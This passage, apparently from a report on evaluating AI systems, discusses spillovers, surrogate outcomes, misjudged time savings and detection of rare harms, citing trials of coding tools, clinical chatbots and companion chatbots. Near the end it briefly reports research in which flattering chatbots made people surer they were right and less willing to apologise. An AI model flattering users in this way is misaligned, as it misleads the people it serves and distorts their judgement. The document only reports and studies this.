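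The evidence that displacement happened is stronger than the evidence on its size. Taken literally, the estimates imply that the programme left the average eligible person in a 50% area almost a point worse off. Counselling is unlikely to destroy jobs, so chance has probably affected the estimates. In preliminary slides from the same year, Crépon and colleagues had calculated that the programme created about twice as many jobs as it displaced. They found displacement among men but not among women, and more of it where unemployment was high. Their later paper concludes that the programme had very little net benefit.

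The trial could also have missed some losses because it followed only young graduates. A graduate who takes a job in a shop may displace an older or less qualified applicant, a problem the researchers themselves raised. Losses are harder to detect if many people share them.

### A stock market pilot with one market

A regulator may have only one market to experiment on, so it cannot leave some areas untreated. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had this problem when it tested a rule on short selling in the stock market. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A rule dating from 1938 let them sell only when a share's price had last moved up, to stop them driving down a falling market.

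In 2004, the commission ordered a pilot that lifted this restriction for some shares. The SEC (2004) ranked the shares in the Russell 3000 index by trading volume within each exchange and chose every third one, leaving the rest as the comparison group. This method leaves little room for favouritism, and although it isn't strictly a lottery, Boehmer and colleagues treat it as essentially random. Companies could not volunteer or withdraw their shares, so there was no self-selection by companies.

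The pilot, part of the Regulation SHO rules, began in May 2005. In July 2007 the commission abolished the restriction for all shares. The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) reports that the commission's economists and four outside teams analysed the pilot, and that their results generally supported this decision.

Boehmer and colleagues later looked for spillovers at both dates, using about 1,000 shares on the New York Stock Exchange. They measured how aggressively short sellers traded by the small margin they gave up when they accepted the price on offer instead of waiting for a buyer. The table shows the change in that margin, in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share price.

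| | Direct effect | Spillover | Total effect on newly exempt shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005: restriction lifted for a third of shares | +3.5 | −1.6 | +1.9 |
| July 2007: restriction lifted for the rest | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.8 |

In 2005, short sellers became less aggressive in the shares that were still restricted, probably because they switched to the exempt ones. The ordinary comparison of exempt with restricted shares therefore gave an estimate nearly twice the actual change in the exempt shares. In 2007, the comparison group was the pilot shares, which had already been exempt for two years, and short sellers became more aggressive in those too. Boehmer and colleagues suggest this happened because lifting the last restrictions made it practical to sell a whole list of shares at once. Trading in the two groups moved together less closely after the 2005 change and more closely after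 the 2007 change, which supports both explanations.

A regulator considering full abolition would want to know the effect of lifting the restriction from all shares. Adding the changes at the two dates gives about 3.0 points for the pilot shares and 2.2 for the others, or roughly 2.5 on average. The pilot's direct effect of 3.5 was therefore too high as a forecast of full abolition. The sum is rough because it ignores any changes during the two years between the dates.

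The spillover estimates are weaker evidence than the direct effects because they come from comparing the same shares before and after each change, while the direct effects come from comparing two randomly formed groups. Anything else that affected the market in those weeks could have contributed to the spillover estimates. Adjusting for market conditions reduced the 2007 estimate from 1.1 to 0.8. The change could have affected every set of shares, so none could serve as a control.

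The spillovers give little reason to think that the commission made the wrong decision. Boehmer and colleagues found that full abolition made trading only slightly more costly, and they still regard randomised pilots as the cleanest way to evaluate a rule change. They advise working out beforehand how a pilot might affect the comparison group. The same advice applies to AI tools on a single national hiring site or freelance marketplace, where users and non-users compete directly and evaluators have no second market to use as a comparison.

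The pilot also gave no evidence about short selling in a crash, which was the original reason for the restriction, because prices never fell unusually fast during the pilot, as the New York Stock Exchange pointed out. No adjustment for spillovers could supply that evidence.

### A chatbot for patients

The best randomised test of spillovers from an AI tool comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how letting patients consult a chatbot before an appointment affected their treatment. They also suspected that seeing patients who had used the chatbot might change how doctors treated everyone.

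The trial therefore randomised in two stages. It first randomly assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. A random half of the online bookings with exposed doctors then came with a link to the chatbot. No patient of an unexposed doctor received one. The trial ran for a month in June and July 2025 and covered 17,676 completed visits.

Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. This matches the chatbot's advice, which was cautious about medicines and favoured tests.

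Chen and colleagues found no spillover to the same doctors' other patients. Patients without a link had similar prescriptions, tests and return visits whether or not their doctor was exposed. The differences between the two groups of doctors also disappeared as soon as the trial ended.

This is good evidence that a few chatbot users do not change how a doctor treats other patients, but weak evidence of what would happen if most patients used one. Patients used the chatbot before 998 visits, fewer than nine per exposed doctor over the month. Doctors could hardly have learned much from so few visits, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the exposure rate in their experiment.

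The design would also miss a spillover that reached every doctor in the hospital. Both groups of doctors presumably sent patients to the same laboratories and scanners. If the extra tests had lengthened the queues, patients of unexposed doctors would have waited longer too, and comparing the groups would not have shown the delay. There were probably too few extra tests in this trial for that to matter, but there might be enough if the hospital gave the chatbot to everyone.

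Patients can also carry an effect from one visit to the next. The researchers randomised each booking separately, so the same patient could get a chatbot link for one visit and not for another. Patients who had been given the chatbot continued to have more tests over the following months. The main results on prescriptions and tests held when the researchers analysed only each patient's first visit.

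### The load on people who review AI-written code

The clearest evidence that AI shifts work onto other people comes from software companies, but none of it comes from a randomised trial. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

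The company came close to its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests each reviewer handled also roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes.

The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same. They regard the result as strong evidence that AI raised output, but not as a precise estimate of the increase. The link between output and review load needs less statistical support. If each developer submits twice as many changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, either each reviewer handles more changes or a smaller share gets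 human review.

Reviewers may have handled the doubled count without doubling their hours by looking at each change less carefully. In that case, part of the burden would fall on people who later maintain the code or depend on it. The flat rate of reversals is reassuring about obvious faults, but subtle ones may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

The extra reviewing could also have distorted the estimate of AI's benefit. Developers who were not using AI still had to review code from those who were. If this left them less time to write their own, the comparison group's output would fall, and the gain from AI would look too large. He and colleagues cannot tell from output data alone how much this happened. Their method, like an ordinary trial, assumes that one developer's adoption does not affect the others' output.

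Reviewers' accounts are consistent with this. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the reviewers surveyed reported more pull requests, and many described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a source of pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the greater volume and size of AI-assisted changes, and authors' carelessness with them, lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. People annoyed by AI submissions may be more eager to discuss them, so these studies are better evidence of how the burden arises than of how common it is.

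### When randomising whole groups is enough

A randomised trial of an AI coding tool could include the reviewers' time if it randomly assigned whole teams to have the tool or not, and recorded the hours of everyone in them. This is called cluster randomisation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the general rule of matching the unit of randomisation to the way people affect one another. It also notes that existing standards for trials largely neglect spillovers.

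Cluster randomisation is enough when spillovers stay inside the groups and the decision is whether whole groups should have the system. In the hiring example, a trial that gave the tool to every applicant in some cities and to none in others would correctly find no effect on hiring. The trial would not work if applicants from the comparison cities competed for the same jobs.

Randomising whole teams can also suit a tool that will remain optional. If evaluators offer the tool to everyone in the chosen teams, the offer effect includes both the users' gains and any losses to their colleagues. But it does not show how much of the effect fell on non-users, because they chose not to use the tool and so are a poor match for the comparison teams. Measuring the effect on non-users requires the second stage of randomisation that Crépon and colleagues used.

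The main cost is a larger sample. People in the same team, class or hospital tend to have similar results, so each additional person in a group adds less information than a person chosen independently. If groups have $m$ members each and a share $\rho$ of the variation in results lies between groups, the trial needs about

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times as many people as one that randomises individuals. With teams of 10 and $\rho=0.1$, that is 1.9 times as many. With hospitals of 200 patients and $\rho=0.05$, it is about 11 times as many.

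Recruiting more people into the same groups soon adds little information. At $\rho=0.05$, a hospital provides no more information than 20 independent patients would ($1/\rho$), however many of its patients are recruited. The University of Maryland's trial had 2,379 students but only 30 instructors. If a tenth of the variation in marks lay between instructors, those students provided about as much information as 270 independent ones.

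Evaluators can find many teams to assign, but programmers may review code for other teams. Assigning whole companies would keep nearly all code review within the assigned groups, but few evaluators could recruit enough companies to detect a modest effect.

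## Choosing measures of benefit

Evaluators can measure benefit at several points in a chain of effects. At the benefits office, caseworkers first have to use the AI drafting tool, which may then save them time on each letter. The office may use that time to increase its output, such as the number of cases closed per week. The final result is that claimants receive the right payment sooner. For other systems, the final result might be better health, learning, income or service.

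A gain at one step between using an AI tool and benefiting from it may not lead to a gain at the next. Caseworkers may spend the time they save checking the tool's drafts, or go home earlier, which benefits them but doesn't help the office close more cases. If the office does close more cases, it may also get more of them wrong. Many evaluations measure only the early steps, because data on use are available within days and cost almost nothing.

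### Believed and measured time savings

The second link, time saved, is not easy to measure by asking people. The best-known evidence for this is METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task.

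Before the random assignment, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). After the study, the same programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

The 19% slowdown also rests on times that the programmers reported, but they only had to record how long a task had taken. To estimate AI's effect, they had to guess how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. METR checked the reported times against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the reported times. The programmers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. But they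 misjudged the difference AI made, which staff had to guess in two of the British Copilot evaluations.

METR fixed the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, because other measures of output can rise without any more work getting done. AI can write longer code that does the same thing, and programmers can split one change into several. On tasks with AI, the programmers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected the work to take, though a difference that size could be due to chance. A trial that counted lines of code could have reported a large gain even though the tools slowed the work down.

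The trial measured the slowdown using early-2025 tools, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects the programmers already knew very well. METR thinks later tools probably did speed developers up. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much sounder summary of the trial than the slowdown.

People do not always misjudge the benefit of AI in the same direction. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviews a trial in which programmers finished a small standard task 56% faster with AI but guessed that they had gained 35%. Among 252 physicians in the same review who used AI to draft their notes, 86.5% believed that they were spending less time on documentation, but their beliefs were unrelated to the measured change. An evaluator therefore cannot correct self-reports by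 subtracting a fixed percentage.

Continued use and satisfaction are even weaker evidence. After METR's trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, perhaps because it made the work feel easier. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 2,898 engineers asked about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. While 86% were satisfied, about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Easier work is a real benefit, but an employer who wants it should measure effort or fatigue directly.

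Average savings across a workforce can be small even where some people save a lot. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates from a survey that AI cut users' working time by 3.8% on average, and about half of users saw almost no change. Even a correct figure for speed may not show what the time was worth, because people may do more of a minor chore if AI makes it ten times faster. In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced, but warned that respondents struggle with complex numerical questions.

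### From code written to software used

The largest study of the later links is Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal records to find out when many of them adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, because many developers from the same year were probably using AI privately.

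The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for people to use.

| | Autocomplete, which suggests code as people type | Agents that write code alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
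| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers who used every generation of tool, including agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing and testing. They fit a model in which extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In a simple form of it, if the input from the previous stage grows to $X$ times its old level and people's own effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows to

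$$Y=\left(0.75\,X^{-3}+0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

times its old level. With autocomplete, lines of code grew to 3.28 times their old level, so the formula gives 1.54 for the next stage, which is the number of files changed. Applying it five times gives 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. However large $X$ becomes, $Y$ never exceeds about 1.59, so unlimited free code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the model's two constants to fit these figures, and they call the model highly stylised.

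The developers chose when to adopt, and people often start using a new tool as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. This suggests that self-selection accounts for a modest part of the gain in commits. The result for releases is harder to interpret because the estimate covers only developers who had made a release shortly before adopting. The effect also grew gradually, so delay may explain some of the shortfall.

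The researchers also looked at whether people used the extra software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or users may have no more attention to give. Either way, counting new apps would have suggested a benefit that had not yet reached users.

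### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is an early or easily measured result that an evaluator uses in place of the one that matters, as when commits stand in for useful software. A good surrogate has to pass a demanding test, which is that the system's whole effect on the final result runs through the surrogate. Write $S$ for the surrogate, $Y$ for the final result and $Z=1$ for people assigned the system. The test is that, for every value $s$,

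$$E[Y\mid S=s, Z=1]=E[Y\mid S=s, Z=0]$$

Using a surrogate outcome assumes that once the evaluator knows someone's surrogate result, knowing whether that person had the system adds nothing to predicting their final outcome. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) make a closely related assumption, that an algorithm affects a patient only through the doctor's decision. This is plausible for an alert that only the doctor sees. It would fail if the tool also lengthened consultations and so kept other patients waiting.

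Passing the test is not enough, because the surrogate may matter very little. If each unit of improvement in the surrogate improves the final result by $b$, then

$$\text{effect on } Y = b\times(\text{effect on } S)+(\text{effect by other routes})$$

The test requires the last term to be zero. Suppose 98 in 100 patients recover with a correct treatment plan and 96 in 100 with a flawed one, since most would have got better anyway. Then $b$ is 0.02, and a tool that raises the share of correct plans by 10 percentage points raises the recovery rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

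Trial data cannot fully confirm that a surrogate passes the test, because the trial randomizes who gets the tool but not who gets a good plan. If the tool helps doctors find the right plan for difficult cases, patients with good plans will be sicker, on average, in the group with the tool than in the comparison group. They will then recover less often, and a good surrogate will seem to fail the test.

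### Better notes in Kenyan clinics

Early and final results can be compared for AI Consult. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool to read clinicians' electronic notes during a visit and warn them of possible errors. Clinicians must view a red alert before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care. When staff later telephoned patients, 3.8% of the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The research team came mostly from Penda and from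 OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 of the clinics, with patients' recovery as the main outcome (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts again rated the notes higher with the tool, and the odds that a note recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

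After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the odds were higher with the tool. The two results probably differ because patients were unevenly spread. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients to the tool group and 24 to the comparison group. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

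Several steps between the tool's advice and a benefit to patients may have been weak. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases. The tool also prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, which the experts graded, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. Antibiotic prescribing, a more direct measure of care, was not detectably better.

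The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If the tool prevented one treatment failure in ten, reducing the rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need more than 70,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, even if it randomised patients individually. The need for such large trials is a practical reason to use surrogates. A ministry that had seen only the fall in errors would probably have overestimated the benefit to patients, though Agweyu and colleagues' result does not show that better notes are worthless.

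### How long to follow people

Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears, but too short for conditions such as high blood pressure. It may also miss changes in how clinicians use the tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

They separate four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose doctors make these numbers of correct decisions per 100 patients.

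| Doctors' experience | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70 |
| Using it for the first time | 80 |
| Still using it after six months | 74 |
| Lose it after six months | 66 |

The immediate effect is 80 minus 70, or 10. The habituation effect is 74 minus 80, or −6, perhaps because doctors have stopped checking the tool's advice. These add up to the global effect of 4, which is what a hospital gains from having the tool throughout. The skilling effect compares doctors who have lost the tool with those who never had it. It is −4 because the doctors who lost the tool have become worse at working alone.

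A one-day trial would show a gain of 10. A six-month trial could also mislead if it randomised patients, so that each doctor had the tool for some and not for others. If partial use changed doctors' habits as much as full use, the trial would compare 74 with 66 and show a gain of 8, twice the correct figure. METR's trial randomised tasks in a similar way, and METR warns that fading skills could make AI look better by slowing people down when they work without it.

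To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no access, and having further groups start or stop using it at staggered times. This design needs more people than a simple trial of the global effect. In their formal results, they also assume that the tool gives a single recommendation and does not change during the trial, which rules out most generative AI.

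The available evidence suggests these changes can be large, for better or worse. Lobentanzer cites a randomised trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, against 68.5% for the others. In Penda's clinics, by contrast, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during Korom and colleagues' study, which suggests clinicians were learning to avoid the errors it flagged.

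Early enthusiasm can also inflate the benefits measured in short pilots. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose 259% in the first week after developers adopted coding agents, but the effect later settled at about 110%. Quality problems may take longer to appear. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research that found software projects adopting Cursor gained speed in the short term but also took on more technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder).

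### Reporting effects by subgroup

An average can hide large differences between people. Lobentanzer cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers, and the best workers' service sometimes got worse.

How an evaluator averages also affects the measured benefit. Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Coding agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so the paper's headline figures describe the typical adopter and overstate the growth in total code.

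*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI saved 20% of the time on design tasks. Product managers accounted for most of the gain, and the saving among professional designers was not statistically significant. These results alone do not show that the tool helps managers more. For example, if managers saved 30%, give or take 20 points, and designers saved 10%, give or take 20, the difference between them would be 20 points, give or take 28. That range includes zero, so the evaluator has to test the difference directly. The 20% figure also covers only people who completed the tasks, which could distort it if AI affected who finished.

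Estimates for small subgroups can be misleading. In METR's trial, the only programmer who reported more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor appeared to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, another programmer told METR that they had misreported their own experience and had also used Cursor for more than 50 hours. Including that programmer's tasks reduced the group's estimated gain to roughly zero.

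Testing many subgroups makes false findings likely. If a tool has no effect in any of ten separate subgroups, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% threshold. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, therefore ask researchers to register in advance how they will look for differences between subgroups.

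### Who picks the measure

Suppliers, employers and the people a system affects may each prefer a different measure. Microsoft advertised that its DAX Copilot, which drafts notes from medical consultations, saved clinicians five minutes per patient. According to Lobentanzer's review, a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, found no significant effect on the time physicians spent in their notes, and another study found a saving of about 46 seconds per patient but an increase in after-hours work on records. Microsoft's figure covers more of the working day than the time spent in notes, so the figures are not strictly comparable, which is a good reason to agree on a measure before the results arrive.

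Measures chosen for convenience can also be unfair. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of institutions that use spending on a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needs. Less is spent on people with poor access to doctors, so they look healthier than they are. An AI system that scores well on this measure may be passing over people who need help. Wilder and Zhou note that digital platforms tend to measure whatever they already record. They want researchers to set out the evidence linking such a measure to people's welfare and, where that evidence is weak, to consider collecting better data.

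Wilder and Zhou also argue that researchers should publish which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them before collecting data. This stops an evaluator from trying ten measures and reporting the one that came out well. Agweyu and colleagues registered their trial and made treatment failure its primary outcome, so readers can tell which result was the main one. The University of Birmingham announced the same trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which gives the favourable secondary result. The university reports the lack of a significant effect on patients immediately below, but someone who read only the headline would miss it.

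Evaluators who fix a measure in advance may choose the wrong one. For instance, time per task became harder to record once developers ran several AI agents at once. Evaluators can still change a registered measure if they publish the reason, report both measures and label the new one as a later addition. Wilder and Zhou exempt small early tests from fixed outcomes so that developers can learn from surprises, but only if the researchers limit their claims to feasibility. Evaluators of a government pilot that will determine whether thousands of people get a system are making a claim about impact, so they should register their measures.

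### When the system changes before the results arrive

A serious objection to measuring final results is that AI systems change too quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of the coding agent Claude Code on early adopters' commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. A regulator that waits two years for a final result may learn about a product that is no longer in use.

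Some of the delay, however, has little to do with waiting for the final result. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patients in July 2025 and needed only 14 more days to see whether treatment had failed. The journal received the paper in December and accepted it the following June. A regulator could ask for the registered main result as soon as the researchers had it.

The later links in the chain also tend to change more slowly than the model. How much a correct treatment plan improves recovery depends mostly on the patients and the available medicines. Evaluators can estimate $b$ in a trial that measures both plans and recoveries, then test the next version of the tool on plans alone, which is quicker and needs fewer patients. This works only if the new version affects patients by the same route. If it starts advising patients directly, for example, evaluators have to measure recovery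 again.

Another option is to keep the comparison group while the developer updates the tool. The trial then measures the effect of having the tool with its updates, which is closer to what a regulator permits than a single frozen version is. But it is hard to tell which update caused a change, and a longer trial gives the comparison group more time to find other AI tools.

Effects on income or chronic illness will still take a long time to appear, so regulators will sometimes have to act on surrogate measures whose link to the final outcome was estimated in older research on other interventions. For example, an estimate of how much later earnings rise when better teaching improves marks may not apply to pupils whose marks rose because an AI tutor did more of their work.

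## Detecting harms

A pilot that can show a benefit may still miss a harm. If an AI drafting tool saves most caseworkers a few minutes a day, most participants will provide evidence of that benefit. But a serious harm may happen to only one person in thousands, appear months after the pilot ends, or affect someone who never took part.

### What it means to find no cases

Suppose a health chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, perhaps by persuading someone who is having a heart attack to stay at home. If a pilot has $n$ users and each has the same chance $p$ of harm, the chance that it finds no cases is

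$$(1-p)^n$$

If a chatbot harms one in 10,000 users, the chance that an evaluation of 1,000 users includes no cases of harm is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. If the evaluators randomly give the chatbot to only half of the 1,000 people, that chance rises to 95%. The same trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as small as 0.18 standard deviations.

Evaluators who find no cases can still work out how high the true rate might be. They look for the rate at which a pilot of that size would find nothing only 5% of the time, which means solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is approximately

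$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a chatbot harms 1 in 10,000 users. If a pilot with 1,000 users finds no cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the real rate. The pilot would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

One case of a chatbot user staying at home with a heart attack would not show that the chatbot caused the harm, because some people do this without consulting one. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would do so without a chatbot, and using one doubles the rate. A randomised trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, far more than the Kenyan trial of AI Consult had.

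Evaluators can also miss a harm by stopping too soon. If an AI system overlooks a slow-growing tumour on a scan, evaluators running a three-month pilot will probably record that patient as healthy. Extending the pilot helps only if they can still trace the patients when the tumours appear.

### When the people at risk stay away

The arithmetic so far assumes everyone faces the same risk. Suppose instead that 1 person in 100 is vulnerable, and the chatbot harms 1 in 100 of these people and nobody else. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. But vulnerable people may be too ill to join a pilot or may distrust it, and researchers often exclude them for their own protection. The table gives the chance that a pilot finds no cases.

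| Number of users in the pilot | Vulnerable people join as often as others | Vulnerable people join a quarter as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 47% |

The upper limit of $3/n$ also applies only to people like the volunteers. Even if vulnerable people join as often as others, a pilot of 1,000 has about ten of them. If none of the ten is harmed, the harm could still affect 26% of all vulnerable users. A pilot that excludes vulnerable people cannot detect the harm at any size.

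Some AI systems mainly put at risk people who have no chance to volunteer. When police try an AI tool that identifies suspects, for example, its mistakes harm the suspects. NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024), a draft by a subcommittee that advised the US government on AI, recommends measuring false searches and arrests, and complaints of abuse, both with and without the tool. It cites research on Miami's Real Time Crime Center, where cases that used the center's technology had 66% better odds of being cleared than similar cases that did not. A higher clearance rate is a benefit only if the police arrested the right people, which is why the subcommittee wants to measure harms as well as clearances. The draft also lists inadequate sample size as a threat to every method it considers, including randomised trials.

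### Harm from heavy use

The danger of a chatbot may depend on how much people use it, which they normally decide for themselves. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 people on how using a chatbot affects loneliness and social life. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Participants had to use the chatbot every day but chose how long to spend on it.

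People who used the chatbot more reported greater loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, and socialised less with other people. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots more, or something else, such as a bereavement, may lead to both. The randomisation does not help separate these explanations because the study did not randomise how much people used the chatbot.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups are causal. For instance, people assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. The early advantages of voice over text also shrank at high levels of use, but this result is only partly causal, because voice or text was assigned at random and heavy use was not. If an engaging voice leads more people into long conversations, the heavy users in that group will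 differ from the heavy users in the text group, and comparing them reintroduces self-selection.

The experiment also could not show whether chatbots make people lonelier than having no chatbot, because everyone in it had one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes this comparison by randomly assigning people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. The researchers checked every day that participants were doing their assigned task, so that use would not vary with mood. They also examined whether people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more affected by it, but these perceptions were not randomly assigned, so this analysis has the same weakness as comparing heavy with light users.

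Surveying the same people repeatedly helps a little in detecting harms. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes one such study, in which people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later. After using them more, they tended to report still more isolation. The researchers asked about events such as breakups and house moves, which rules out some other explanations, but a gradual decline that began before the first survey could produce the same pattern.

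Researchers could hardly assign lonely people to spend four hours a day with a chatbot. They could use an encouragement design that randomly invites existing heavy users to cut down. However, the most dependent users may not cut down when asked.

The measured harm also depends on what people would do instead. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a blog post by benmtappin, describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online. Watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. The experiment did not include time with friends or family, and a chatbot might look harmful in that comparison.

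The same essay discusses research that found flattering chatbots made people surer they were right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise, compared with people who talked to a chatbot that did not flatter them. That comparison suits a developer deciding whether to make its chatbot less flattering. A regulator considering a ban on the chatbot needs to know how people behave after talking to their spouses and friends instead, who may flatter them too.

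### Counting harms after release

Release can reveal harms that a pilot was too small to find. If a million people use the health chatbot, a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users will produce about 100 cases. Calculating the rate of harm requires both the number of people harmed and the amount of use, measured in users, hours or miles. Each way of counting misses some of the people harmed, some of the use, or both.

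| Way of counting | Missing from the numerator | Missing from the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Harms that nobody noticed, linked to the system or chose to report | Usually the number of users and how much they used it |
| Mandatory reports by companies | Harms below the legal threshold, or that the company never heard about | The amount of use, unless the law also requires companies to report it |
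| Official records linked to lists of users | Harms that do not lead to a hospital visit, police report or other record | Users whom the evaluators cannot match to the records |

Voluntary reports are best at revealing kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, because one detailed account can show how the harm happened. They are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because the share of cases that people report can change. If a chatbot causes 100 cases of harm and people report one in twenty, there will be 5 reports. If people report half of the cases after a newspaper story, there will be 50, and the harm will seem to have increased tenfold even if the number of cases is the same. Donated chat logs can also be unrepresentative, because people who agree to share them may use chatbots more intensively, and be less happy, than those who refuse.

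A legal duty to report reduces the first of these problems. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to national authorities. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if somebody died. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of this duty, but the practical date also depends on the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems.

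The duty applies once the provider has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. This works well for a surgical robot that cuts the wrong tissue, but less well for the chatbot. If one patient stays at home with a heart attack, the provider may reasonably think the patient would have done so anyway, and the harm may be visible only in the total number of such cases.

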